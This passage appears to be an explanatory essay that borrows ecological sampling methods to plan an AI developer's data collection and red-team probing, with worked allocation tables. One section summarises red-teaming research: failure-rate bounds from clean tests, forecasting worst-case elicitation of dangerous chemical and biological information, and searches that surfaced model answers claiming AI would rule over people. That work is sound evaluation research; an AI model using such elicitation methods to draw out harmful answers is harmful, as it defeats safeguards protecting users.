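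In a short reply, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse* (2015), Welsh and colleagues argued that cases where the correction works don't refute their example. Their main point was that ecologists can't tell from the data whether the correction helps or harms in their case.

For ordinary surveys, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues make the stronger case, because leaving the data uncorrected means assuming that visits never miss a species that is present. Unstable estimates are also less of a problem for a developer, who can add visits far more cheaply than an ecologist can. When effort is limited, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues recommend enough visits to give an 85–95% chance of detecting the species where it lives. If p is 0.3, that means six to eight probes per cell.

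However, the extreme unevenness that they regard as unusual in birds is probably common in language models, where some requests trigger a failure half the time and others once in a million. The correction is therefore most useful for failures that turn up fairly often wherever they exist. As an equivalent of playing recorded frog calls, the developer could train a copy of the assistant to have the failure in some cells and not others, then check whether the statistical model's estimate matches.

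### What a clean test can show about rare failures

Some failures matter even if they happen once in 10,000 conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a developer can learn about such failures from a test that finds none. Kaur compares two possibilities, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean test of n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

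[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is one in 100, finding no failures across all 520 divides the odds of that rate by about 14, which is strong evidence against it. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts without a failure for a rate of one in 100, about 4,600 for one in 1,000 and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds for rates below about 14 in a million.

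Kaur examined eight published test sets with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 responses. None was large enough to do the same for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses, which requires about 3,000 prompts. The invented developer would need 720,000 prompts to run 3,000 in each of 240 cells. A test that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

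These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many versions of one template. If each template has 25 versions and results within a template are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. A tester who sends 100 probes and adjusts each one based on the last response has run only one trial. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' requests.

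The limit is weaker for a test that is better at finding failures. Suppose a team of testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If unsafe models fail on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a single campaign in which the team finds nothing is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. To know the 90% figure, the developer has to try the team on a model that it knows has the failure. Kaur notes that companies rarely report doing this.

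### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones and colleagues measure how likely each request is to produce the failure, which they call the request's elicitation probability. This gives more information than recording only whether the failure occurred. A developer can estimate the probability by sampling many answers to the same request or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the model's output probabilities.

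Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) increases in a roughly straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

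Suppose the developer tests 1,000 requests, and the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the top one in 1,000 has 1%. The logarithm of 1% is two thirds of the logarithm of 0.1%, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again. The forecast is therefore about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 13% for the worst of 100,000. Although no request in the test seemed likely to fail more than once in 100 answers, the developer should expect one of the first 100,000 requests after release to fail about once in eight.

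Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and comparing them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

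Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same answer. A smaller test sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 requests. Its forecasts of the worst request's elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average.

The forecasts depend on only ten requests, so a different test set could give a noticeably different line. They also assume that users will send the same mixture of requests after release. The developer could draw its 1,000 requests from its log, but the forecast would then have the same gaps as the log.

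Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model fails on a single request. They blend the model's next-word predictions with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request as the original model's share increases. The logarithm of this rate falls in a nearly straight line, which they extend to estimate the rate for the original model alone. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method identified the requests that would eventually succeed as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. It requires a version of the model in which the failure is common, and the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold for other models or failures.

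### Searching by category of request

Forecasts estimate how bad the worst requests are likely to be without identifying them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Rahn, Qi and colleagues search for categories of ordinary request in which a model departs from its intended character. Each category is a short description of a type of request, such as requests in Chinese about family roles.

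In their system, one model proposes categories and another writes realistic requests that fit them. The model under test answers the requests, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. A filter identifies requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find failures that would surprise an innocent user. A category's score combines the scores of its requests.

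Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of improving the search. One uses reinforcement learning to train the proposing model to suggest categories that score higher. The other keeps a pool of the worst individual requests found so far, uses a strong language model to identify what they have in common, and tests new requests from that category and from broader ones with some of the same features. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of requests. The pool method usually found them faster.

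They found one category that combined language, topic and format. Requests about the timeline of future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule over people when the requests were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The invented developer's grid has languages and topics but no formats, so this failure would be spread thinly across many cells, and a few probes in each would probably miss it. The developer could add the category to its grid as a new cell and write training examples for it.

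A search of this kind is adaptive, so its results can't show how common failures are. If it finds nothing, Kaur's calculation applies, and the developer needs to know how often the search succeeds against a model that has the failure. The search also favours any category where the scoring model makes false alarms, so a person should reread the answers before the developer acts on them. Rahn and colleagues used public collections of conversations to train the models that propose categories and write requests. Those models would write few realistic requests in a language that is rare in the collections, so the developer would have to gather its own Swahili requests before searching in Swahili.

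## Choosing where to collect next on a fixed budget

The invented developer now knows of more gaps than it can afford to fill. At least 27 of its cells have no examples, most of its Swahili chat examples are machine translations, and its probes have revealed a failure in each of 80 cells. Suppose it can pay for 10,000 new examples. It has to choose which cells to add them to before it knows how much they will help.

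Ecologists make a similar decision when they plan a survey. They may go to the area with the fewest records, the area least like those they have surveyed, the area where their predictions are least certain, or the area where one more record would change their estimates most. These rules often lead to different places. None accounts for price, so the developer also needs a way to divide its money between cheap and expensive examples.

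### Emptiest, or least like the rest

The developer needs only a table of counts to fill the emptiest cells first. But the developer can't use counts to rank the 24 empty cells for unattended tasks in Bengali and Swahili, because all of them are at zero. This method also doesn't account for neighbouring cells. An empty cell whose neighbours have plenty of data may matter less than a nearly empty cell whose neighbours have little.

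Survey-gap analysis takes into account how similar places are to each other. An ecologist measures conditions such as temperature and rainfall across a region and treats a difference in conditions as a distance. Each place has a distance to the most similar surveyed place, and the sum of these distances measures how much the surveys have missed. The best new site reduces this sum the most. This is a version of the p-median problem, which planners solve when they place facilities to minimise the total distance from people to their nearest one. The method works for species if each species is common only within some range of conditions, so that places with very different conditions hold different species.

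The developer can try this on its 20 combinations of language and setting. It counts a combination as covered if it has at least 200 examples, which leaves six uncovered. It then invents distances between settings and between languages. The four settings run from plain chat to unattended tasks, each one unit from the next. Any two languages are three units apart, except Spanish and Portuguese, which are half a unit apart.

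| Uncovered combination | Examples | Distance to the nearest covered one | Reduction in the sum if filled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swahili, tools that act | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Swahili, unattended tasks | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Swahili, look-up tools | 108 | 1 | 3 |
| Bengali, tools that act | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Bengali, unattended tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese, unattended tasks | 120 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The combination of Bengali and unattended tasks has no examples, but it scores half as high as the combination of Swahili and tools that act, which has 12. Filling the Swahili combination also brings Swahili unattended tasks closer to a covered combination. After the developer fills it, the next-best choice reduces the sum by 2, and each later choice reduces it by 1 or less.

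Funk, Richardson and Ferrier (2005), in *Survey-gap analysis in expeditionary research*, used the method to plan expeditions in Guyana. They combined existing records of plants, birds and insects with measurements of temperature, rainfall and rock type, and saw a similar sharp drop in the value of further sites after the first ten. Eight of those ten were in the south-east, where almost nobody had collected because politics had kept the area closed for years. The government had no immediate plans to open it, so the researchers left it out and ran the analysis again for the rest of the country. A developer may likewise find that its largest gap is in conversations it has no permission to collect. It can move on to the next gap, but it should keep the closed one on its list.

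The method counts a site as surveyed even if the survey was poor. Funk and colleagues therefore dropped sites with too few collections or species from the list of surveyed places, much as the developer did with its threshold of 200. If the developer had counted any combination with at least one example as covered, its 12 Swahili examples would have hidden that gap. The method also needs a reasonable amount of data to start with. In Guyana, insects had the fewest records, and most of the candidate sites for them looked equally far apart.

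### Nearly eight years of targeted surveys

Bush Blitz, an Australian government programme with the mining company BHP and the charity Earthwatch, sends teams of specialists to poorly known places to look for species. *The value of targeted biological surveys* (Ware, Williams and colleagues, 2024) evaluated its 36 expeditions from 2009 to 2017 by comparing their records of six groups of plants and animals with those that reached Australia's national database from all other sources over the same years.

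On average, the expeditions found one species new to the database per 1.7 sites, while the other sources found one per 98.7 sites. Three quarters of the other sources' sites were plant records, and Australia's plants were already well known, so the difference depends heavily on the group. From the published counts, the expeditions' advantage was about 240-fold for plants but only about tenfold for moths and butterflies. However, the expeditions found more new species of moths and butterflies, about two per site, than of plants, about one per four sites. For the developer, targeted collection will probably also beat ordinary collection by the widest margin in cells where ordinary collection has stopped finding anything new, but find the most in cells that nobody has explored.

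The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where people collected. Bush Blitz sent experts to look for undescribed species, while the other records came from people with many aims, including repeated monitoring of the same sites. Some existing collections were also missing from the database, which may have made the expeditions look more productive. Ware and colleagues didn't compare costs. Bush Blitz funded the analysis, and some of the researchers worked for the programme.

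In a second, more direct test of site choice, the researchers re-sorted the surveyed sites into the order the distance rule would have picked and compared this with the order in which people had visited them. New species usually accumulated faster in the rule's order, although the order of the Bush Blitz sites made little difference for spiders, moths and butterflies, and plants. So the distance rule seems to help, but it probably accounts for only part of the programme's success.

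The researchers also improved on the simple distances in the developer's example. They first modelled how quickly the mix of species changes along each environmental measurement, then rescaled the measurements to match. A five-degree difference in temperature therefore counts for more where it comes with a larger change in species. Similarly, the developer should base the distance between two cells on how differently the assistant ought to behave in them, not on how different the text looks.

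Ware and colleagues point out that their rule doesn't account for how many species a site is likely to have. If two sites are equally unlike the rest, an expedition should go to the one likely to have more species. Similarly, the developer should multiply each cell's distance by its weight in the target distribution, to avoid spending money on an unusual cell that hardly any customer will reach.

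Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *WiCompass*, applied the same idea to machine learning systems that estimate a person's posture from radar signals. Existing radar datasets repeat the same few movements so often that randomly discarding 70% of the training samples raised the error by less than 2%. But leaving out one of 27 actions raised the average error on that action from about 51 mm to 122 mm. The team compared the radar data with a large archive of motion-capture recordings to find missing postures, then collected new radar data for them. The resulting models did better on unfamiliar postures than models trained on the same amount of conventionally collected data.

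Before choosing what to collect, Liang and colleagues removed extreme outliers from the candidates. Without such a filter, choosing whatever is least like the existing data will waste money on oddities. They also had a reference collection much broader than their own data. The developer has no such archive of everything customers might ask, so it has to rely on its written grid, perhaps using public collections of conversations to add requests the grid's writers forgot.

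### Least certain

Ecologists can also send people to the squares where a species distribution model is least certain. This is a form of adaptive sampling, which means choosing each new round of collection based on the results of earlier rounds.

*Adaptive sampling by citizen scientists improves species distribution model performance* (Mondain-Monval, Pocock and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation of Great Britain with 50 invented communities of 50 species each. Simulated volunteers visited 20,000 of the country's roughly 217,000 one-kilometre squares, following the real habits of butterfly recorders, and had a one-in-five chance of noticing each species present. The team fitted each kind of model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

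The volunteers then made 2,000 more visits. Under one rule, they kept to their habits. Under the other five, they redirected 1%, 10% or 50% of their effort to squares without records, squares where rare species probably lived, squares with uncertain predictions, squares with both uncertain predictions and few records, or squares with both uncertain predictions and rare species.

Adding 2,000 visits that followed volunteers' old habits slightly increased the models' average squared error, though two other measures of accuracy improved marginally. The four rules that relied on the model's predictions all reduced the error by similar amounts, and most of the improvement came from the first 1% of visits redirected. Sending volunteers to empty squares helped only when the redirected share was large, and it always helped less than the rules that used a model.

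The simulation is good evidence that some direction is better than none, but weak evidence about how little is enough, so it doesn't show that the developer needs to direct only 100 of its 10,000 examples. The 1% means different things under different rules. For the rule of visiting empty squares, it means that 20 of the 2,000 visits went to squares without records. For the rules that used a model, the paper's equations apply it as a weight on the model's score when they set every square's chance of a visit, so these rules may have redirected more than 20 visits. The paper's results fit this explanation, because the rule of visiting empty squares matched the others in records from new places only when it redirected half of all visits.

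Even under the better rules, about a quarter of the species' models got worse after the new visits, compared with about half when volunteers kept to their habits. Models of rare species were the most likely both to improve greatly and to get worse. The developer should therefore check each cell as well as the average after a round of collection.

The developer could measure uncertainty by training several copies of the assistant on different parts of the data and looking for cells where they disagree, but this takes a lot of compute. It takes less to send one assistant the same request many times and see how much the answers vary. However, an assistant that has learned the wrong rule for refunds may give the same wrong answer every time, so its uncertainty in that cell would look low. Probe results are a better guide to such cells.

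### Most influential

The fourth rule is based on how much one more record would improve a particular estimate, which ecologists call the record's marginal value. Callaghan, Poore and colleagues measured it for birds in Greater Sydney in *Optimizing future biodiversity sampling by citizen scientists* (2019). They used 25,995 eBird checklists submitted between 2010 and 2018 to estimate how 235 species had changed over time. For each checklist, they calculated how much each species' trend would change without it, then added up the sizes of the changes. A checklist that doesn't include a species can also have a high value, because the absence may be a sign of decline.

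Callaghan and colleagues then looked at what made the 2018 checklists valuable, and found only weak evidence that a visit to an unsampled site was worth more than a visit to a sampled one. The difference could be distinguished from chance on a grid of 25 km squares, but not on grids of 5 km or 10 km, and at 50 km every square had already been sampled. The number of days on which people had already visited a site was the strongest predictor of value on three of the four grids, and sites with long gaps between visits were also valuable. They recommend visiting a mixture of popular sites and places far from recent sampling.

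This result is compatible with the Bush Blitz evaluation because the two studies measured different things. Repeated visits to one place show change over time, while visits to new places show where else a species lives. The researchers expect unsampled sites to be more valuable for species distribution models, and across all of Australia, where the gaps are much larger than around Sydney. They could also measure the value of only those empty squares that somebody chose to visit in 2018, which may not be typical.

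The developer wants both to check whether each new version of the assistant has become worse and to find new training examples. For the first aim, it should send probes to the same cells every time, but cells it has already covered many times are a poor place to look for new examples. A high marginal value can also come from an error, because a mislabelled conversation may move an estimate more than any correct one. The developer should therefore read its most influential examples before it collects more like them.

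A companion essay, *Improving big citizen science data* (Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues, 2019), argues that a project has to choose its question before it can value a record. It also suggests rewarding volunteers for looking in valuable places instead of for finding particular species, because rewards for finds encourage people to chase rarities. The developer could follow this advice by paying reviewers for each assigned conversation they read, since reviewers paid for each failure would soon learn which cells produce failures and keep reading from those.

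### When simple rules are safer

All but the simplest of these rules depend on a model, which in turn depends on the data the developer already has. *Bayesian adaptive design for citizen science data collection* (Savery and Luca, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing 5 to 50 new survey sites for a simulated species in Belgium. Three needed no model and picked random sites some distance apart, sites with the fewest records, or a mixture of sampled and unsampled sites. The others used a model's predictions. Some of these simulated the data a new survey might bring, removed one site's data at a time, and chose the sites whose removal changed the model most, which is close to the rule of choosing the most influential record.

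When there were already many records, these leave-one-out methods most often gave the most accurate predictions and estimates. When records were sparse, the ranking changed completely. Some model-based methods still did better on many measures, but their results varied a lot between simulations, and the three simple methods were steadier. Savery and Luca conclude that simple methods are safer when little is known, and that model-based methods have more to offer when there is plenty of data. They simulated only one species, and the best method also depended on how success was measured.

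For the developer, this suggests using different rules in different languages. In English, it has enough examples and probe results to find the cells where the assistant is weak and focus on those. In Swahili, it would do better to spread its new examples widely across topics and settings until it has enough for a more elaborate method.

Savery and Luca also tested the effect of favouring sites that volunteers find convenient. Favouring sites near main roads did little harm, because Belgium has main roads almost everywhere. Strongly favouring sites near Ghent, where the species was relatively scarce, increased the prediction error, and with some methods the model's estimate of its own uncertainty fell at the same time. The same could happen to a developer that collects mainly in languages for which it already employs good writers.

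### Adding prices

Some places cost a survey team more to reach, and some examples cost the developer more. A conversation with a Swahili-speaking pharmacist who can judge advice about medicines costs more than one with an English-speaking generalist. In *Mapping on a Budget*, Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) include survey costs when choosing sites. They train models to predict conditions on the ground from satellite images, and part of their aim was to advise Togo's agriculture ministry, which surveys 2,000 households a year and had a small budget to add more.

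They start with the places that the existing survey covers and look for an additional set that meets two conditions. The total cost must stay within the budget, and a model trained on all the data should make the smallest possible error across the whole country. Nobody can solve this directly, because the error is unknown until someone has collected the data and trained the model. They therefore replace the error with a score that depends only on how many examples each group has:

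U = −λ Σ γ n^(−1/2) − (1 − λ) N^(−1/2)

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of examples in a group and γ is the group's share of the population that the model has to serve. N is the total number of examples. The score is negative and rises toward zero as examples accumulate. An extra example raises it more in a small group than in a large one with the same share, because n^(−1/2) falls steeply at first and then flattens. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the balance between groups matters compared with total size. According to the paper's text, the score reduces to pure size when λ is 1, but in the formula this happens when λ is 0, and only the groups count when λ is 1.

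The idea behind the score comes from Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*. They proposed that a model's error on one group follows this pattern:

error ≈ σ² n^(−p) + τ² N^(−q) + δ

The first part shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate. The second shrinks as examples from any group accumulate, since a model also learns about one group from the others. The last part, δ, is error that more data can't remove. Betti and colleagues in effect set both powers to one half and ignore differences between groups in σ, τ and δ, which gives a score that can be calculated before collecting any data.

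They tested whether the score distinguishes good training sets from bad ones. Using data on population density in the United States, they drew sets of 100 to 1,000 places at random, in clusters or near large cities, and trained a model on each. They then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Among sets drawn at random, size alone had a correlation of 0.96, so a more elaborate score could not do much better. Across all three kinds of set, size had a correlation of only 0.38. The score's correlation was 0.35 when places were grouped by state, 0.51 when they were grouped by the content of their satellite images, and 0.54 when they were grouped by land cover. Grouping places by their characteristics therefore worked better than grouping them by administrative borders, which agrees with the tests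 of climate grids in Mexico.

In the main experiment, the team simulated surveys that had covered only some regions, such as two of Togo's five or ten of India's 28 states, and charged more for data from new regions. They compared their score, with λ at 0.5, against three simpler strategies: adding more data from the same regions, buying as many clusters of places as possible, and picking clusters at random. The table gives some of their results as R², the share of variation the model's predictions explain. The last column shows the best grouping for each row, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

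| What the model predicts | Extra budget | Before | Same regions | Random clusters | Best version of the score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soil acidity, Togo | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Household consumption, India | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Household consumption, India | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Population density, US | 50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
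| Tree cover, US | 500 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The score usually did best, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs, and it sometimes did clearly worse than another method. With the smallest budget for US population density, continuing in the same regions worked best. Random clusters did well in Togo and India, where they usually beat collecting as many clusters as possible, so going to new places accounted for much of the benefit. In Togo, the gains shrank as new regions became more expensive. These results are reasonable grounds for preferring the score to habit, but a developer would probably get much of the same benefit by spreading its examples at random over its neglected cells.

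### How many examples for each group

With λ at 1, the score leads to a simple rule for dividing a budget. The developer wants to make the sum of γ / √n as small as possible while spending no more than a budget B. If an example in a group costs c, then spending one more unit of money on that group lowers the sum by about:

γ / (2c n^(3/2))

If this amount were larger for Swahili than for English, the developer could improve the result by moving money from English to Swahili. At the best division, the amount is the same for every group, so n^(3/2) must be proportional to γ / c. This gives the rule:

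n ∝ (γ / c)^(2/3)

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the target distribution, another makes up 10%, and every example costs one unit. With a budget of 10,000, the rule gives about 8,123 examples to the larger group and 1,877 to the smaller one, nearly twice the smaller group's proportional share. This agrees with Rolf and colleagues' finding that the best allocation overrepresents minority groups even if the only aim is to reduce the average error. The next table compares this division with two alternatives. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own examples, and is scaled so that the proportional division's error equals 100.

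| Division (larger / smaller group) | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average, weighted by share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional: 9,000 / 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The rule: 8,123 / 1,877 | 105 | 73 | 97 |
| Equal: 5,000 / 5,000 | 134 | 45 | 112 |

The rule lowers the average error by only 3%, but it lowers the smaller group's error by 27% while raising the larger group's by 5%. A developer who wants to give the smaller group more weight than its share of traffic, for instance because mistakes there do more harm, can raise the group's γ and recalculate.

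If examples for the smaller group cost four times as much, the rule gives about 7,316 examples to the larger group and 671 to the smaller one. The smaller group gets about a third as many examples as before, but its share of the budget rises from 19% to 27%.

The rule assumes that the developer starts with no examples. A developer that already has some should apply the rule to the totals after collection and drop any group that already has more than its share. Suppose that the target distribution is 40% English, 20% Spanish, 15% Portuguese, 15% Bengali and 10% Swahili, that examples cost the same in every language, and that the developer has 43,200 examples and will buy 10,000 more. English already has 24,000 examples, which is more than the rule would give it out of the new total of 53,200, so it gets none of the new ones. The 10,000 new examples go to the other four languages as follows.

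| | Held | To buy | To buy, if machine translations don't count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 8,400 | 500 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 5,400 | 1,950 | 1,440 |
| Bengali | 3,000 | 4,350 | 3,840 |
| Swahili | 2,400 | 3,200 | 4,720 |

The last column leaves out the 1,900 Swahili examples that came from machine translation. Leaving them out moves about 1,500 examples to Swahili, so the developer needs to check the quality of its existing data before dividing the budget.

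### Where the square-root law fails

The rule assumes that error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, but a different power changes the allocation only moderately. If error falls with n^(−p), the rule becomes n ∝ (γ / c)^(1/(1+p)). In the example with shares of 90% and 10% and equal costs, the smaller group gets about 1,470 examples if p is 0.25 and 2,500 if p is 1. Both are well above the 1,000 it would get under proportional allocation and well below the 5,000 it would get under an equal split.

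The law's behaviour near zero is a bigger problem. Rolf and colleagues assume that it holds only once a group has some minimum number of examples. Below that number, a few more may teach the model nothing reliable. But the formula values the first example in an empty group more than any later one, so the rule gives a few examples to every cell with any weight. With the budget spread over 240 cells, many of these purchases would be too small to help. New cells also come with fixed costs, such as finding and training a Bengali writer who understands refund law. The developer should therefore set a minimum purchase per cell, perhaps 50 examples, and leave out the cells that don't justify it.

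The law also assumes that every group benefits from its own examples. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that many don't. They took models that classify coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions or online comments, and fine-tuned each on datasets of the same size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

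Neither a small share of the original training data nor poor performance by the original model consistently predicted which groups would benefit. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the earlier chest X-ray data, but giving them a larger share brought no improvement. Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit power laws like that of Rolf and colleagues, but small changes in the data changed the fits a great deal.

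Their alternative is to look inside the original model before fine-tuning. If it represents two groups in almost the same way, what it learns from one should apply to the other, and the balance between them should matter little. If it represents them differently, each group needs its own examples. Across their datasets, the distance between groups inside the model correlated with how much balance mattered. Their proof covers only fine-tuning of a model's last layer, and their experiments covered only yes-or-no classification, so it is unclear how far the result extends to an assistant that writes long answers. But the check takes little work. The developer could compare the assistant's internal representations of refund requests in Spanish and Portuguese, and if they largely overlap, it could collect other data instead of the 1,950 Portuguese examples. When data from elsewhere improves performance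 in a weak cell, the count in that cell is a poor guide to what the cell needs.

Transfer between languages also means that the best division can change with the size of the budget. Under the allocation rule, each group's share of the examples is the same whether the budget is 10,000 or 10 million. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports that the best division of pretraining text favors simpler languages and those with less text when the budget is small, then shifts toward more complex and diverse languages as the budget grows, because the model keeps learning from them for longer. Models trained on the paper's divisions did about 1.85% better on average than models trained on the alternatives, so the choice of division may make only a modest difference.

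Tests of an allocation should keep the total amount of data fixed, because a strategy could otherwise do better simply by using more. *Budget-Xfer* (2026) compares training on one related language with training on several to improve performance in African languages. When a language runs out of sentences, the paper redistributes the shortfall so that every strategy uses exactly the same number.

### One round or several

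The developer could estimate how quickly the model improves on each group as examples are added, instead of assuming a law. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) use such estimates, along with estimates of each group's cost per example, to divide a fixed budget. Their adaptive method did better than dividing the budget equally or in proportion to population. Rolf and colleagues found that a small first sample can guide a later round of collection, for example to raise the accuracy of the worst-served group without lowering overall accuracy.

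Machine learning researchers call the repeated version active learning. They train a model, use it to choose the next examples, get people to label them, and train again. Betti and colleagues explain that this works well for labelling satellite images or for telephone surveys, where each label is quick and costs about the same, but rarely suits surveys on the ground. A survey of farms needs vehicles, trained staff and a route, so its organisers usually have to plan everything before they see any results.

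The developer's collection falls between these. It can get 200 more conversations on a new topic from its existing English reviewers within days, so it can choose English examples in many small rounds. Recruiting Swahili-speaking pharmacists is more like an expedition. Once hired, they should cover all the Swahili medicine cells the developer expects to need, including some that don't look urgent yet. Each round also requires another training run and set of probes, and if the rounds are too small, the developer won't be able to tell improvement from chance.

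Two or three rounds are probably a good compromise. The developer could use 2,000 of its 10,000 examples in a first round, spread widely over the thin cells, with 50 examples in some cells and 200 in similar ones. The difference in failure rates between them would show roughly how much additional examples help. If failures in Bengali refunds fall from 30% to 12% while failures in Swahili medicines stay at 40%, the developer should put more money into Bengali refunds and find out what is wrong with the Swahili examples before it buys more. If it always collected where the assistant does worst, it would spend all the remaining money on Swahili medicines.

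## Obtaining examples for a gap

Under the allocation rule, the invented developer buys 4,720 Swahili examples if its machine translations don't count, but the rule doesn't cover where to get them. The developer can have people write or record them, search existing collections, or generate them with a model. These sources differ in price and in what they leave out. Ecologists have evidence that adding a second source can be worthwhile because it has different gaps from the first.

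### Blending two biased sources

Biome is a Japanese phone app that suggests a name for a photographed plant or animal and awards points for each record. Users submitted more than five million records between its launch in 2019 and July 2023. In *Boosting biodiversity monitoring using smartphone-driven, rapidly accumulating community-sourced data*, Atsumi, Nishida and colleagues (2024) tested whether these records improve species distribution models for 132 land animals and plants. They trained some models only on traditional data, mostly from official river surveys, museums and other institutions, and others on data in which half the records came from Biome.

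For endangered species, the models needed an average of 2,336 traditional records to score above 0.9 on an accuracy index that runs from −1 to 1, compared with 338 records from the blend. The researchers think this is because traditional surveys concentrate on natural areas, while Biome's records are spread fairly evenly from city centres to wild land. The blended data therefore give a model more information about the towns and suburbs where a species doesn't live.

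Species varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 3,718 and 571 records. The researchers also had no independent test set. A quarter of their test records came from Biome, and when they tested on traditional records alone, the two kinds of model did equally well. Each species' best score was also about the same with either kind of data, partly because the blend often ran out of records sooner. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. The study is good evidence that adding a source with different biases does no harm and can save collecting effort, but the sevenfold saving probably depends on which records are used for testing.

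The conversations that the developer's contractors write are its equivalent of the traditional survey. They tend to be polite, complete and on topic, while customers' own messages are often short, misspelled or angry. A few hundred transcripts from a pharmacy's help desk in Mombasa, collected with permission, could teach the assistant things that another thousand contractor-written conversations would not.

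### Paying people to write or record examples

Human-written examples usually cost the most. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) describes writing requests and responses by hand as a bottleneck for languages with little data. The developer should also budget for examples it can't use. Biome's automatic filters kept only 45% of the records, discarding zoo animals, garden plants and anything that no reliable user had posted or commented on.

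Atsumi and colleagues then had experts check 1,420 of the remaining records, half from common species and half from rare ones, for which good records are harder to replace. Among records of wild organisms, the species name was right in 95% of those from common species and 87% of those from rare species. For insects, the figures were 92% and 75%.

The developer should copy the design of this check. Suppose a batch of 1,000 conversations contains 20 from thin cells. If a reviewer rereads 50 at random, on average only one will come from a thin cell, and the batch may look fine even if most of the 20 are wrong. Rereading all 20 and 30 of the others takes the same time and shows how many of the 20 are wrong.

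Rewards affect what people collect. Biome gives more points for rare species, and Callaghan and colleagues warn that this kind of reward will lead volunteers to seek out rarities. It also runs "quests" that give extra points for records from particular places, which is closer to their advice. Similarly, a developer that pays extra for difficult conversations will probably get some that are very unlikely to occur in practice.

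Bad batches of human writing are often too uniform. If 20 writers produce 500 requests with hardly any singletons, they may be following the examples in their instructions too closely. Some may also be pasting in a chatbot's text, which is like submitting a garden plant as a wild one. Reviewers can look for phrases that several writers share, and the developer can ask writers where each scenario came from.

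### Searching existing collections again

Old logs, support tickets and public collections of conversations take little work per example to search, but the work needed to find a useful one depends on how rare it is. Suppose one public conversation in 2,000 is a Swahili question about medicines, an automatic search finds 70% of these, and one in ten of the conversations it flags is relevant. To get 100 examples, the developer has to search about 286,000 conversations and have Swahili speakers read the 1,000 that the search flags.

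A search also can't find examples that the collection left out, and it misses any that don't resemble the query. A bad batch typically matches the words of the request but not the need. The Swahili word for medicine, *dawa*, also appears in the term for toothpaste, so a keyword search for it would return questions about toothpaste. Reviewers will notice this quickly if they read the examples, but not if they only count matches.

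If the search finds too little, the developer can alter existing examples so that they fall inside the gap. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCREENHAYSTACK* for models that operate computers by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. They pasted icons in three formats into ten screenshots, at every position on a 40-by-40 grid, which gave 48,000 probes. All five models they mapped had blind zones, where accuracy fell although the icon and the instruction stayed the same.

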